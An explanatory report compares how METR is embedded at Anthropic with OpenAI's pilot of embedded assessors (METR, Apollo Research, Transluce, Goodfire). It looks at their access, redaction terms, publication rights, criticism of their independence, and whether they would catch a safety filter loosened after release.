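Anthropic has since begun to give a METR team much closer access, which *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) calls "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, a workspace in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools. Anthropic reasons that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so evaluators should see that material and share their conclusions.

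As Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, METR publishes its own results and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions, and it soon required heavy ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November with its main conclusions intact but most of its best evidence redacted. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

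METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted content. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they still cannot check METR's reasoning. This matters because METR thought much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

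Anthropic's stated reason for those redactions would not justify hiding a filter's catch rate. Knowing that a biology classifier stops 97% of harmful requests would not help a competitor train a more capable model. The company could more plausibly cite the risk of misuse as a reason to withhold the classifier's rules or a known gap.

Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered "No" a month before the arrangement began. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors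 who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

The criticism that METR lacks power is stronger than the criticism of its honesty. Its May review went against Anthropic in public, which a captured evaluator would have avoided. But METR can only publish what it finds. Bank supervisors usually keep their findings confidential, but they can demand changes.

An evaluator that depends on invitations from companies also has to stay on good terms with them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which any company could leave silently. That probably made it easier to persuade the four competitors to take part, but it also would have let a company worried about its results drop out of the report without explanation.

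### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee level" access for outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors for a pilot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to.

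Depending on the task, assessors can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe the limits of its own work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

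Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from an employee's casual mistake. But if an engineer told Apollo that a new filter missed dangerous requests more often than the old one, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then report the refusal, but it could not report the engineer's account without obtaining its own test results.

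| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Whatever each agreed task requires |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it; METR discloses that it happened | OpenAI can redact confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect |
| Delay | The October assessment appeared on 5 November | OpenAI can ask for one |
| Right to publish | Yes, without a company veto | Yes, within agreed terms |
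| Early subjects | How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Training, internal use, alignment tests and monitoring |

### Do the evaluators see changes after release?

OpenAI's pilot assessments are not set up to examine filters that the company loosens for customers. OpenAI said the first assessments would cover safeguards for models "during training and internal use". METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. The pilots are also short, with Transluce's lasting six weeks and Apollo's four months. Even with a wider scope, they could miss a filter that OpenAI loosened next summer.

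Anthropic's arrangement could cover such a change more easily. Amodei described the evaluators' role as verifying that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess models and their training. If loosening a filter broke a written commitment, checking the change would clearly be part of that role. If the commitment were only to "robust" safeguards, someone would have to tell METR that the filter had changed, and METR would have to decide for itself that the change deserved attention. Anthropic has not publicly promised to notify METR or give it a comparison each time a safeguard is loosened.

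Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. For a biology filter, SecureBio has the most relevant tests, in its BioTIER benchmark. Anthropic already works with SecureBio, but it gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators. If SecureBio could run a classifier and its replacement on the same questions before the switch, it could tell the public in one sentence whether the catch rate had fallen, without revealing any questions or rules.
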